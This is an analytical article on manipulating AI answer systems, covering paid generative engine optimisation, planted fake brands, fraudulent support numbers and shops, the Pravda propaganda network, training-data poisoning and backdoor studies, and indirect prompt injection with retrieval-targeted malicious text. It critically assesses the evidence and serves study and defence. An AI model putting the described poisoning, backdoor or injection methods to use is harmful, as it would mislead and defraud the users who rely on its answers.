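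The same tests give a better idea of how recent models respond than the Cornell study does. Bi and colleagues presented each false claim as a bare assertion, inside a natural-looking guide or review, and with apparent support from several sources. Once exposed to the claim, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed the invented brand in 29.7% of runs with the bare assertion, 38.6% with the guide or review, and 51.6% with the apparent support. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.6 were 33.3%, 47.6% and 46.8%. Each rate seems to rest on only about 60 runs, so small differences mean little. The ranges are close to GPT-4o-mini's 38–51% in the Cornell study, but whole pages written to persuade are a harder test than one added sentence, so similar rates don't mean the models are equally easy to mislead.

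## Paid promotion and fraud aimed at AI answers

Bi and colleagues tested invented sunscreens and power banks, from which nobody stood to profit. On the live web, companies pay marketers to get them into AI answers, and fraudsters try to get false phone numbers and fake shops into them. Proving that such an attempt did damage requires evidence that somebody planted the content, that an answer repeated it, and that a person lost something as a result. Most reported cases include evidence of only one or two of these.

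### From better web pages to invented customers

GEO got its name from *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*, a 2023 paper by Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues. They gave a language model the top five Google results for each question, rewrote pages in nine different ways, and measured how much of the answer then came from the rewritten page. One of their measures gives more weight to sentences near the start:

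visibility of a page = Σₛ (words in s × e^(−position of s / number of sentences)) ÷ words in the answer

The sum covers every sentence s that cites the page. In an answer of ten equally long sentences, a citation in the second sentence adds about 0.08 to the page's visibility, and one in the ninth adds about 0.04.

Adding quotations, statistics and references to a page raised its visibility by up to 40%, while stuffing it with keywords did little or nothing. Pages low in the search results gained most. Adding references to all five pages raised the fifth-ranked page's visibility by 115% and lowered the top page's by about 30%. The main tests used GPT-3.5, so the percentages are dated. They also apply only to pages the AI system has already retrieved, and a made-up statistic counts as much as a real one.

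Most of what GEO firms sell looks like older search optimisation, such as clearer pages, answers to common questions and mentions in the trade press. Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026) cites a forecast that the GEO market will grow by 33% a year, to $7.3 billion in 2031. At that rate, the market would be worth about $1.8 billion in 2026, compared with the $80 billion conventional search optimisation industry.

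*On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization* (Ge, 2026) proposes judging whether GEO is lawful by its truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality. Invented brands and made-up reviews fail on truthfulness. A paid comment from a supposed customer can fail on transparency even if everything it claims about the product is true.

Marketing companies have run their own tests with invented brands. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) describes a test by the agency Fractl in which AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of runs, though that was the highest result, not the average. About half of the suggested brands changed when Fractl asked the same question twice, so a single recommendation is weak evidence.

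In Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, an invented brand had an official FAQ page, while a blog, Reddit and Medium carried false stories about it. Microsoft's Copilot blended material from all three. ChatGPT cited the FAQ in most of its answers, and Claude kept saying the brand didn't exist, apparently because it couldn't find any of the pages. Ahrefs calls ChatGPT's behaviour robust, which is fair if a stranger is lying about an honest company. But if the company is fraudulent, an assistant that relies on the official FAQ will repeat whatever the company wrote there.

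### Marketing on Reddit

Reddit suits undisclosed promotion because people go there for the opinions of users with nothing to sell. In 2024, 404 Media reported on software that finds suitable Reddit conversations and posts AI-written comments promoting a client's product. The main aim then was to influence Google's results. AI answers give marketers another reason to post such comments, and moderators of supplement communities told Zhang and colleagues in 2026 that marketers were already trying to influence those answers.

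Moderators can notice several new accounts praising the same peptide, but they can't see whether Gemini or ChatGPT later used one of the comments. Their reports are therefore evidence of planted comments but not of any effect on answers. The closest estimate of that effect comes from the Cornell simulation, in which 10% of supplement reports named a non-existent compound. That rate might be enough for a marketer, since posting a comment costs almost nothing.

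### The wristband on Chinese television

China's state broadcaster holds a consumer-rights gala every 15 March to expose dishonest businesses, and in 2026 one of its targets was GEO. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the programme featured Apollo-9, a fictitious smart wristband that supposedly had quantum-entanglement sensors and could measure blood glucose without a needle. After more than a dozen promotional articles went through a commercial GEO platform, two mainstream AI models began recommending the wristband in reply to questions about wearable devices. *China Probe* (Jungco, 2026) adds that it outranked real products.

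Cheng writes that the broadcaster's reporters created the wristband and that the models responded within hours, whereas Caixin Global credits an industry insider and says it took days. Either way, planted articles changed the answers. The demonstration is somewhat more impressive than the hot-dog ranking because the wristband had real competitors. But a television exposé shows the attempts that worked, so it can't give a success rate. By contrast, most systems never cited Liu and colleagues' articles about an invented keyboard.

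ByteDance responded that such systems had not affected its chatbot, Doubao. That is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' results from the same spring, when Doubao often cited their planted articles and picked up a post from the $14 purchase. Alibaba said that similar technologies did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the problem, because a model whose reasoning is sound can still reach a false conclusion from a false page.

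China has no specific rules for GEO services. Zhao Binghao, a law professor whom Caixin Global cites, thinks existing advertising and competition laws don't clearly cover AI-generated content, and wants faster legislation and higher penalties. Ge is more optimistic about current law and argues that courts and regulators could build a workable system from the rules on false publicity, advertising labels and unfair competition.

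### Earnings reports for sale

Caixin Global also describes a more expensive service, which costs about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000) a quarter. A GEO executive says that listed companies, their public relations firms and GEO vendors now meet before earnings releases to shape the answers investors will get from AI systems. The vendors spread the preferred account on platforms that the systems draw on, and some clients pay them to plant damaging information about competitors.

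The vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI system about the company's earnings will see the tailored version. They can't check this because they can't see investors' conversations. At most, they can ask the systems their own test questions and count how often the tailored version appears.

The guarantee may also be easier to meet than it sounds. A company's own announcement is usually the main source on its earnings, so an answer may repeat the company's account whether or not anyone paid a vendor. To show that the service works, a vendor would have to compare answers with and without the planted articles. Attacks on competitors would be a better test because the target's own announcements would contradict the planted text. Caixin Global's AI-generated summary of its article gives no results for such attacks.

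The summary cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to distort a model. Those documents were in the model's training data, so the result has little bearing on articles that a system finds by searching.

### Seven hundred thousand posts about companies

A police case from the same spring is easy to confuse with GEO. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that two suspects in Shanghai, Liang and Guo, ran more than 4,000 social media accounts from five computers and three virtual servers. They used AI to rewrite trending stories about carmakers and financial firms into false or insinuating articles, producing more than 100 in five minutes. The operation generated about 700,000 posts, 80 million views and just over 80,000 yuan in profit.

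That is around 114 views and 0.11 yuan (less than two US cents) per post. Internet Info Agency's *Over 4,000 Self-Media Accounts Smear NIO* (2026) describes the carmaker NIO as a target and says the company plans to sue. The incident entry in OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Targets Chinese Car Companies, Leading to Arrests* (2026) also lists Xiaomi and Volvo as targets, and says the police charged the pair with illegal business operations.

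The suspects used AI to write the posts and made their money from the traffic. None of these reports mentions an attempt to influence AI answers or an answer that repeated the smears. Some of the posts could still have ended up in answers, because Chinese answer systems cite social media, and in that case the suspects would have unintentionally done what a GEO vendor does.

### False customer-service numbers

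Fraudsters have planted false support numbers in Google results for years. According to Gizmodo, a report by the AI security company Aurascape found that the numbers also appeared in Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. A caller who thinks they have reached Apple is talking to the scammers.

In September 2026 three Israeli researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, described a much larger campaign, which they call Dark Sourcery. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the researchers' detection system found active attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Wells Fargo. Thousands of new posts with false contact details appear every day on social networks and on government and university websites. Deleting them doesn't always help, because AI systems can still read archived copies.

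The posts include PDF files, reviews and pages for fake support desks, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026). ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews sometimes presented the false phone numbers as the company's own. A customer who calls one to change a flight reaches a professional-sounding call centre, which offers to make the change but asks for card details or charges far more than the airline would.

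The campaign targeted 374 brands, but that count doesn't show how many of them AI systems gave out false numbers for, or how often. Vigilance, the security company that published the research, sells protection, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Independent figures would therefore be useful, but the companies best placed to produce them have shown little interest. Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers fall outside its reward programme for reporting vulnerabilities, and OpenAI closed their report because it couldn't reproduce the results consistently.

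OpenAI's reason is weak. Suppose ChatGPT gives a false number in 5% of answers to a certain question. A reviewer who asks ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing only correct answers. The reviewer could easily conclude that the problem had gone away, even though 50 of every thousand people who asked would still get the false number.

However, a wrong phone number alone is not a sign of fraud. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* reports a test of seven AI models using 178 questions about brands. Seer is a marketing agency that advises brands to fix their support pages, so it too has a commercial interest, but even a much lower error rate would produce many wrong numbers without any attacker. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes a Spanish engineer whose private number the two systems had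 given out. In three months, he received at least eight calls or messages from people trying to reach pharmacies and other businesses.

The September campaign differs from the other cases because the researchers found both the planted posts and the answers, and because the people on the phone pretended to represent the airline or the bank.

### Risky shops in 4% to 15% of answers

The best-known figures on shopping fraud come from Podqi, a company that sells brands protection against counterfeits. In September 2026 it asked Perplexity, ChatGPT and Gemini the same questions about online shops, alternative sellers and regional websites for 151 brands. The two rounds of questions produced 6,795 answers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's,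 or about 9% overall.

These percentages include every answer that mentioned a risky site, even to warn against it. Of these answers, 57% recommended the site as a place to shop, 34% listed it without a warning and 9% warned against it. So about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site.

ChatGPT warned users in 24% of the cases where it showed one of these sites. If each system answered the same number of questions, ChatGPT must have given most of the warnings, and Perplexity and Gemini warned users only about 3% of the time. Gemini's advantage therefore came from rarely showing these sites, not from being good at recognising them.

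"Risky" covers shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses that a fraudster could take over later. Nobody could have been cheated through the abandoned addresses at the time of the test. The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds, within a month, so the figures may already be out of date.

Podqi's results don't show that anyone tried to fool the chatbots. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026), which relays The Verge's report on the test, presents the test alongside Germain's hot-dog hoax as a sign of how easy chatbots are to fool. But a fake shop needs a website anyway, and its owner may have written the site for people who arrive from Google or an advertisement. An answer system that can't tell the shop from the real one may then recommend it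 even though no one attacked the system.

Several test results suggest that the systems select sources poorly. Answers to questions about regional websites and international delivery included risky sites 16% of the time, and the systems sometimes made up regional shops for brands that had none. Risky sites appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones, which have fewer genuine pages to compete with a fake. In one answer, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. That guarantee may have come from the fake shop, or Perplexity may have added it.

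A model can also make up a dangerous web address without any planted text. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* examined 97 domains that a model had suggested for various brands. Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, five belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered or inactive. A criminal who learns which unregistered domain the model tends to suggest can register it and use it for fraud.

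Netcraft also found that Perplexity gave a fake Wells Fargo login page as its top link. A fraudster had certainly built the page, but perhaps only to use in emails. To distinguish an attack from an AI system choosing bad sources, researchers could look on other sites for pages about the shop that have no purpose except to be retrieved. They could also ask an ordinary search engine the same questions. If it returned the fake shops just as often, there would be little reason to suspect an attack aimed specifically at AI systems.

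### Who lost money

Podqi's test used prepared questions, so it can't show how many real shoppers followed a link or paid a fake shop. The reports on Dark Sourcery describe what happens to callers but name no victims and give no total for the losses.

Tech Edition's *Google’s AI results show fake support numbers, raising scam concerns* describes an earlier case in which Alex Rivlin, who owns a real estate firm, used AI Overviews to look up the cruise line Royal Caribbean's customer-service number and got a fraudulent one. According to the Washington Post, which reported the case in August 2025, Rivlin gave his card details to the person who answered and later found fraudulent charges. Somebody must have published that number, since a model is very unlikely to produce a working scam line by chance. It is unknown whether they were targeting AI Overviews or ordinary Google results.

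| Case | Planted to influence AI answers | Repeated in an answer | Somebody harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing on Reddit | Moderators' reports | Not shown | Not shown |
| Apollo-9 wristband | Yes, as a demonstration | Yes, by two models | No, there was nothing to buy |
| Earnings reports | One executive's account | Only the vendors' guarantee | Not shown |
| Posts about carmakers | No, planted for traffic income | Not shown | Damage to the companies, but not through AI answers |
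| Dark Sourcery | Yes, according to the researchers | Yes, in some answers | Fraud described, victims not counted |
| Royal Caribbean number | Planted, possibly for ordinary search | Yes | Yes, one named victim |
| Risky shops | Not shown | Yes, in about 9% of answers | Not shown |

The lack of known victims is weak evidence that there are few. Someone who pays an inflated fee to a fake airline agent may get the new ticket and never learn that the agent was fake. A shopper who receives a counterfeit may blame the shop without mentioning that a chatbot recommended the shop. Banks and police could learn more by asking fraud victims where they found the phone number or website.

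## The Pravda network and text published to reach training data

Governments and their supporters also publish text that ends up in AI answers. The most studied case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites named after the Russian word for "truth". The sites copy all their posts from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites, and publish them in bulk in dozens of languages. Some researchers think the text is mainly for machines, both the answer systems that search the web now and the models that developers will train on it later.

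### Fifteen million articles and few readers

In February 2024 VIGINUM, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025, but the sites kept operating. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) reports that CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks the sites, had collected 15,046,455 articles from 88 websites in 47 languages by 28 October.

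CheckFirst's previous total was just over 7 million. The company has since gone back through the archives and recovered old articles it had missed, so the increase does not mean that the network has doubled its output. The network published 6.8 million articles in 2025, or about 18,600 a day, and 5.2 million in the first ten months of 2026, or about 17,300 a day.

The sites get few visitors. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), one English-language site had 955 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for the state broadcaster RT. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably producing text for large language models (LLMs), a tactic it called "LLM grooming". NewsGuard says it has confirmed that this is the aim.

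The evidence for that aim is circumstantial. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI", but NewsGuard does not show that he has any role in the network. The network started in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its founders probably did not have chatbots in mind. A site with 955 visitors a month may just be unsuccessful propaganda. Bulk copying could also be a cheap way to fill ordinary search results, or to impress whoever pays for it. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

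The purpose is clearer in a case involving Israel. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website that claimed to belong to an American think tank. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm created it, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The site published 124 reports in nine days on subjects such as Gaza and antisemitism, using technology built to get content cited by ChatGPT and similar tools (Wullman, *124 reports in nine days*, 2026). Ynet's Hebrew edition reports that officials concede millions were spent with unimpressive results so far.

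### One answer in three, or one in twenty

The most-quoted figure on the Pravda network comes from NewsGuard's March 2025 audit. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three prompts for each claim. The first was a neutral question about the claim, the second was a question that assumed it was true, and the third was an attempt to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for bypassing its safeguards. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.6% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.2% and did neither in 18.2%.

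Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test that April, with 13 yes-or-no questions and four chatbots: ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They asked the questions from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city, and got 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim.

Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Three more concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The other five closely followed narrow claims in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia.

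| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well-known claims | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's questions | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Narrow claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

NewsGuard found links to Pravda articles in 56 of its 450 answers, or 12.4%. The two studies found roughly similar rates of chatbots citing the network when asked about its stories, but different rates of chatbots repeating its claims.

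The wording of the questions probably explains much of that gap. NewsGuard has not published separate results for its three styles, so the rates in this example are invented. If chatbots repeated a false claim in 5% of answers to neutral questions, 25% of answers to questions that assume the claim, and 70% of answers to requests for misinformation, an audit with equal numbers of each would report 33%, and one with only neutral questions would report 5%. Requests for misinformation also measure something different from the other two styles, because the chatbot has not misled a user who asks for misinformation and gets it, though that user may go on to mislead others.

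But wording can't be the whole explanation. When NewsGuard asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots said yes. Alyukov and colleagues asked the same question a few weeks later. By then, NewsGuard had published its widely cited report, and the chatbots' searches could find its rebuttal of the story. The second study also didn't include six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots.

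The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether the chatbot had confirmed the claim. They also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation, which seems only partly fair, since NewsGuard's published rules treat such answers as debunks. Their complaint about transparency is stronger, because they published all 13 of their questions, while NewsGuard published neither its full list of questions nor the results for each chatbot. NewsGuard also sells products for AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

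### Grooming and data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, because questions about well-covered claims never produced such citations. The evidence comes from only three questions, but it is consistent with the hot-dog case and the tests with invented products.

Alyukov and colleagues present data voids as an alternative to grooming, but the two are compatible, because grooming is something a publisher attempts and it is likely to work where there is a data void. Riddle, a publication on Russian affairs, likewise argues that their findings do not contradict the broader trend in NewsGuard's. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure stories, while Pravda copies everything. That is a reasonable argument about intent, but a network that copies everything into 47 languages will fill some voids whether or not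 it means to, and users will get the same answer in both cases.

Data voids also explain the citations better than they explain the false answers. Gemini's rate of 13.5% works out to 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet Gemini never cited a Pravda site. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, so Gemini may have answered from its training or read a page without citing it. Across all four chatbots, only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

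NewsGuard's results have a similar gap. Only 56 answers linked to Pravda, and some of those were debunks, so fewer than 56 of the 151 answers that repeated a claim linked to it. Since the network only copies claims published elsewhere, many of the false answers might have been the same without it. NewsGuard's statement that 3.6 million Pravda articles are now "incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems is a large exaggeration, since the chatbots cited 92 articles.

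ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, also found that popular models rarely cite Pravda links.

### Newer audits

Three audits from 2026 test newer systems, though none is limited to the Pravda network. In July the British think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models concerning claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin and now under EU sanctions. According to a summary by InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site, about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% refuted them.

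In their August test, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. They asked one neutral question about each narrative and one that assumed it was true. The chatbots clearly debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. Microsoft Bing's AI summaries failed to do so most of the time.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, an organisation that rates disinformation risk, reports the worst results. GDI chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%.

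These figures include answers that handled the claim well. Asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counts this as repeating the claim, although a careful journalist would write something similar. When Claude repeated a claim, it presented it as true in 28% of answers (about 20% of all its answers), compared with 48% for Mistral (about 34% of all its answers). Mistral's eight answers to the Volnoye question ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as settled fact.

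| Audit | Questions | Systems | What counts as a failure | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each asked neutrally, with the claim assumed, and as a request for misinformation | 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral questions | 4 chatbots | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | 5 models | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
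| NPR, August 2026 | 15 false claims, each asked neutrally and with the claim assumed | 6 chatbots | Anything short of a clear debunk | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little mainstream coverage | 2 models | Presenting the claim as true | 20% and 34% |

The table can't show whether chatbots are getting better or worse, because the questions and the scoring changed each time. It also can't show how often ordinary users receive propaganda. Google told NPR that questions like the ones tested are rare in normal use, and Alyukov and colleagues also think few people would ask them. Only the AI companies have the data to check this, and Google has an interest in saying that such questions are rare.

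NPR also found that, for the most part, the AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search engines listed them. Such sites appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled Claude, or they may have appeared mostly when it could find little else on the subject.

### Partisan sites posing as local news

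American political groups have a similar opportunity. In September 2026 two NewsGuard analysts reported in *Politico* on "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as independent local news outlets. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes their findings. NewsGuard asked seven chatbots questions based on what six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites had recently published about candidates and issues in the midterm elections. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited one of these sites. ChatGPT did so in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%. Only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

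The figure applies only to subjects the sites had covered, so a typical election question would presumably produce fewer such citations. The cited story may also be accurate but one-sided. Most of the answers cited other sources as well, but in 7.7% of answers a pink slime site was the only source cited in the text.

Chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones. The analysts think this may be because the left-leaning sites publish more. If they are right, publishing more text gets a site cited more often, as the Pravda network's operators presumably hope. Data voids are also likely in local politics, since a candidate for a minor office may get little coverage elsewhere.

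A wrong answer about a candidate, like a wrong phone number, is weak evidence that someone planted the error, because such errors are common. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

### Getting into the training data

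So far the effects could all have come from search. Publishers may also hope to change the model itself through its training data.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that outsiders could get material of their choice into large public datasets. Some datasets were lists of web addresses, and the content at an address could change after the dataset's creators had looked at it. The researchers estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large image datasets in 2022. The 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia that PoisonedRAG relies on also comes from this paper. These figures describe how much of the data outsiders could alter, not what a model would learn from it.

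Articles from the Pravda network have entered at least one widely used source of training data, the public web archive Common Crawl. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's disinformation research group, DFRLab, found 37 English-language Pravda articles in the archive as of November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

That is a steep rise, but a single monthly release of Common Crawl contains about 2 billion pages. Even if all 40,000 articles were in one release, they would make up 0.002% of it. Developers also filter the archive and remove duplicates before training, which should remove a larger share of a network of copied articles than of most sites.

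DFRLab then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had memorised propaganda. It gave the model the opening of a known article and checked whether the model could complete it. The model reproduced an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model could not reproduce text from RRN, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The number of archived pages is evidently a poor guide to what a model will memorise.

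The test provides no evidence about Pravda itself, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab nevertheless writes that this material will "almost certainly skew" future answers, which goes well beyond its results. Memorising an article also doesn't mean that a model will treat it as true. A model that can recite the RT story may still call it false when asked, and having seen the story may even help the model recognise it.

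Some Pravda content may reach training data indirectly, through Wikipedia. In 2025, CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to the network's sites in 44 language versions of Wikipedia, according to Nelly P. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) warns that these links launder the network's content. If a Wikipedia editor repeats a claim and cites Pravda for it, a filter that removes Pravda's own pages will leave the claim in place.

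### What 250 documents did

People who worry about this route often cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included malicious documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to poison the model at every size, although the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. If the attack had required a fixed share of the data, the largest model would have needed about 43 times as many malicious documents as the smallest.

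They tested a narrow effect that security researchers call a backdoor. The documents paired a rare trigger phrase with random text, and models trained on them produced gibberish when a prompt contained the phrase but otherwise behaved normally.

Common Crawl contains 160 times as many Pravda articles as the attack needed documents, but this does not show that the network has published enough to succeed. The attack's trigger phrase meant nothing outside the 250 planted documents. They were practically all the model saw about it, however much clean text the researchers added, which probably explains why the number needed stayed constant. For a claim about laboratories in Ukraine, the training data also includes news reports, fact-checks and encyclopedia articles that contradict it, so the number of false documents an attacker needs would probably grow with the number of true ones.

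A model can also produce gibberish without any change in what it treats as true. To show a changed belief, researchers would have to find the false claim in answers to many differently worded questions from users who don't know about any trigger. The claim would also have to appear after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

An earlier experiment, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), came closer to this. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tried to change the beliefs expressed in the answers of models with up to 7 billion parameters, and also to make the models produce gibberish. The changes in belief were still measurable after further training when 0.1% of the training data was malicious, and the gibberish persisted with only 0.001%.

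For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 15 billion tokens. If the average Pravda article has 500 tokens, the network's entire output since 2023 is about 7.5 billion tokens, and the 40,000 archived articles contain 20 million. The 0.1% is not a minimum, and a single obscure claim might need much less, but the archived articles are far below the share that the experiment used to change beliefs.

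DFRLab says the 250-document study showed that a few documents can "compromise the answers" of very large and highly capable models. The study did not test whether documents could make a model state false claims, and its largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was much smaller than the 405-billion-parameter model DFRLab used.

### Slower, harder to aim and harder to detect

A page can affect search-based answers within a day, as Ray's fake core update did. It can affect a model through training only after a crawl collects it, it passes the developer's filters, and the developer releases a new model. A publisher who wanted to influence a November election through training would have to know in advance which claims would matter and which models voters would use.

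Aiming is difficult for the same reason. Someone who plants text for search can ask the question the next day and revise the page if the answer hasn't changed. With training, feedback takes months or years, and the publisher can't tell whether a failure came from the crawler, the filter or the model. For example, DFRLab found that Common Crawl had saved many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, without their text, because its crawler does not run the scripts that load it.

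If an attempt succeeds despite these obstacles, its influence is hard to trace. An answer based on a search may cite the planted page, but one that comes from training has no link for an investigator to follow. To measure Pravda's influence properly, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once without the network's articles, which is far too expensive for a large model. Developers regularly change how a finished model answers with further training, so DFRLab's claim that retraining the model is the only cure is probably too strong. But they have to know about a false claim before they can correct it.

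The best evidence that published text can shift a model's answers involves far more text than any network of fake sites produces. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese than when they asked in English. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom and attribute it to state control of the media. A government that controls most of what people publish in a language can prevent competing accounts from appearing, so it doesn't need to outnumber them.

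Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that models may answer questions about false claims much better if their training data includes fact-checks of those claims.

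## Instructions hidden in web pages

In indirect prompt injection, a web page contains instructions addressed to the model, and the attack works if the model follows them. The hot-dog ranking, the false phone numbers and the Pravda articles relied instead on a model treating a page's claims as true.

In the lawn example, a page that falsely describes a weedkiller as safe for pets gives the model bad evidence. If the page instead contains an instruction to recommend the weedkiller, it gives the model no evidence at all, but a model that follows it might recommend the product even if every other page described it as dangerous. The instruction is also easier for a filter to detect, because a command addressed to an AI is out of place on a page about lawns, while a false sentence about pets looks much like a true one.

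### Why a model can mistake a document for an instruction

The software joins the question, the retrieved documents and the operator's standing instructions into one sequence of tokens, although the formula y = F(q, R(q, D), P) shows them as three separate inputs. The model writes its answer from the whole sequence. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces the weakness to this design, which has no reliable way to keep instructions and data apart.

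Developers can put markers around a retrieved page and train the model to ignore commands inside them. But because the model learns this from examples, the training may work on nearly all pages and still fail on an unusual one. Databases once had a similar problem with commands hidden in user input, and programmers largely solved it by sending commands and input separately, but a language model has no separate channel for commands. Users also sometimes want a model to follow instructions on a page, for example when they ask it to install a program using an online guide.

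The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when it mostly meant users typing commands to override a chatbot's own instructions. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, then a few weeks old, by hiding instructions in a web page that the chatbot read.

### Text that no search returns

A hidden instruction has to reach the model before the model can follow it. Many experiments don't test whether the instruction would reach the model. They guarantee it, for example by putting the instruction in the user's latest email and then asking the assistant to reply to that email.

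In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether malicious texts would be retrieved from 11 standard collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each collection, they took 100 ordinary questions, added one malicious text per question, and checked whether it appeared among the top five results. When they left the texts as written, none appeared in the top five in any collection.

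The text had nothing to do with the questions, which makes this result less surprising. The result also applies only to an instruction published without other content. If a site owner hides one in a page about lawn care, a search for lawn care can return the page because of its ordinary content.

When Chang and colleagues designed the text to be retrieved, it ranked in the top five results for nearly every question in most of the collections. They assumed the attacker knows the question, can add one item to the collection, and can use the retriever's embedding model (the E in the formula for retrieval) through its normal paid interface. The attacker can't see the model's parameters or the rest of the collection.

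That access is much less than white-box access, but more than an outsider has against ChatGPT or AI Overviews. An outsider can't write to the index and doesn't know which embedding model the product uses, or whether it uses only one. Text prepared for one embedding model often worked less well on another, and Chang and colleagues suspect that an attacker needs at least a good guess at the model. They didn't test live web search.

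A single retrievable document could make most of the 11 open models tested give a fixed answer to unrelated questions. Models with extra training in following instructions were generally easier to hijack than the versions without it. Larger models were no safer, although the largest had only 32 billion parameters.

### Fifteen thousand instructions, many of them defensive

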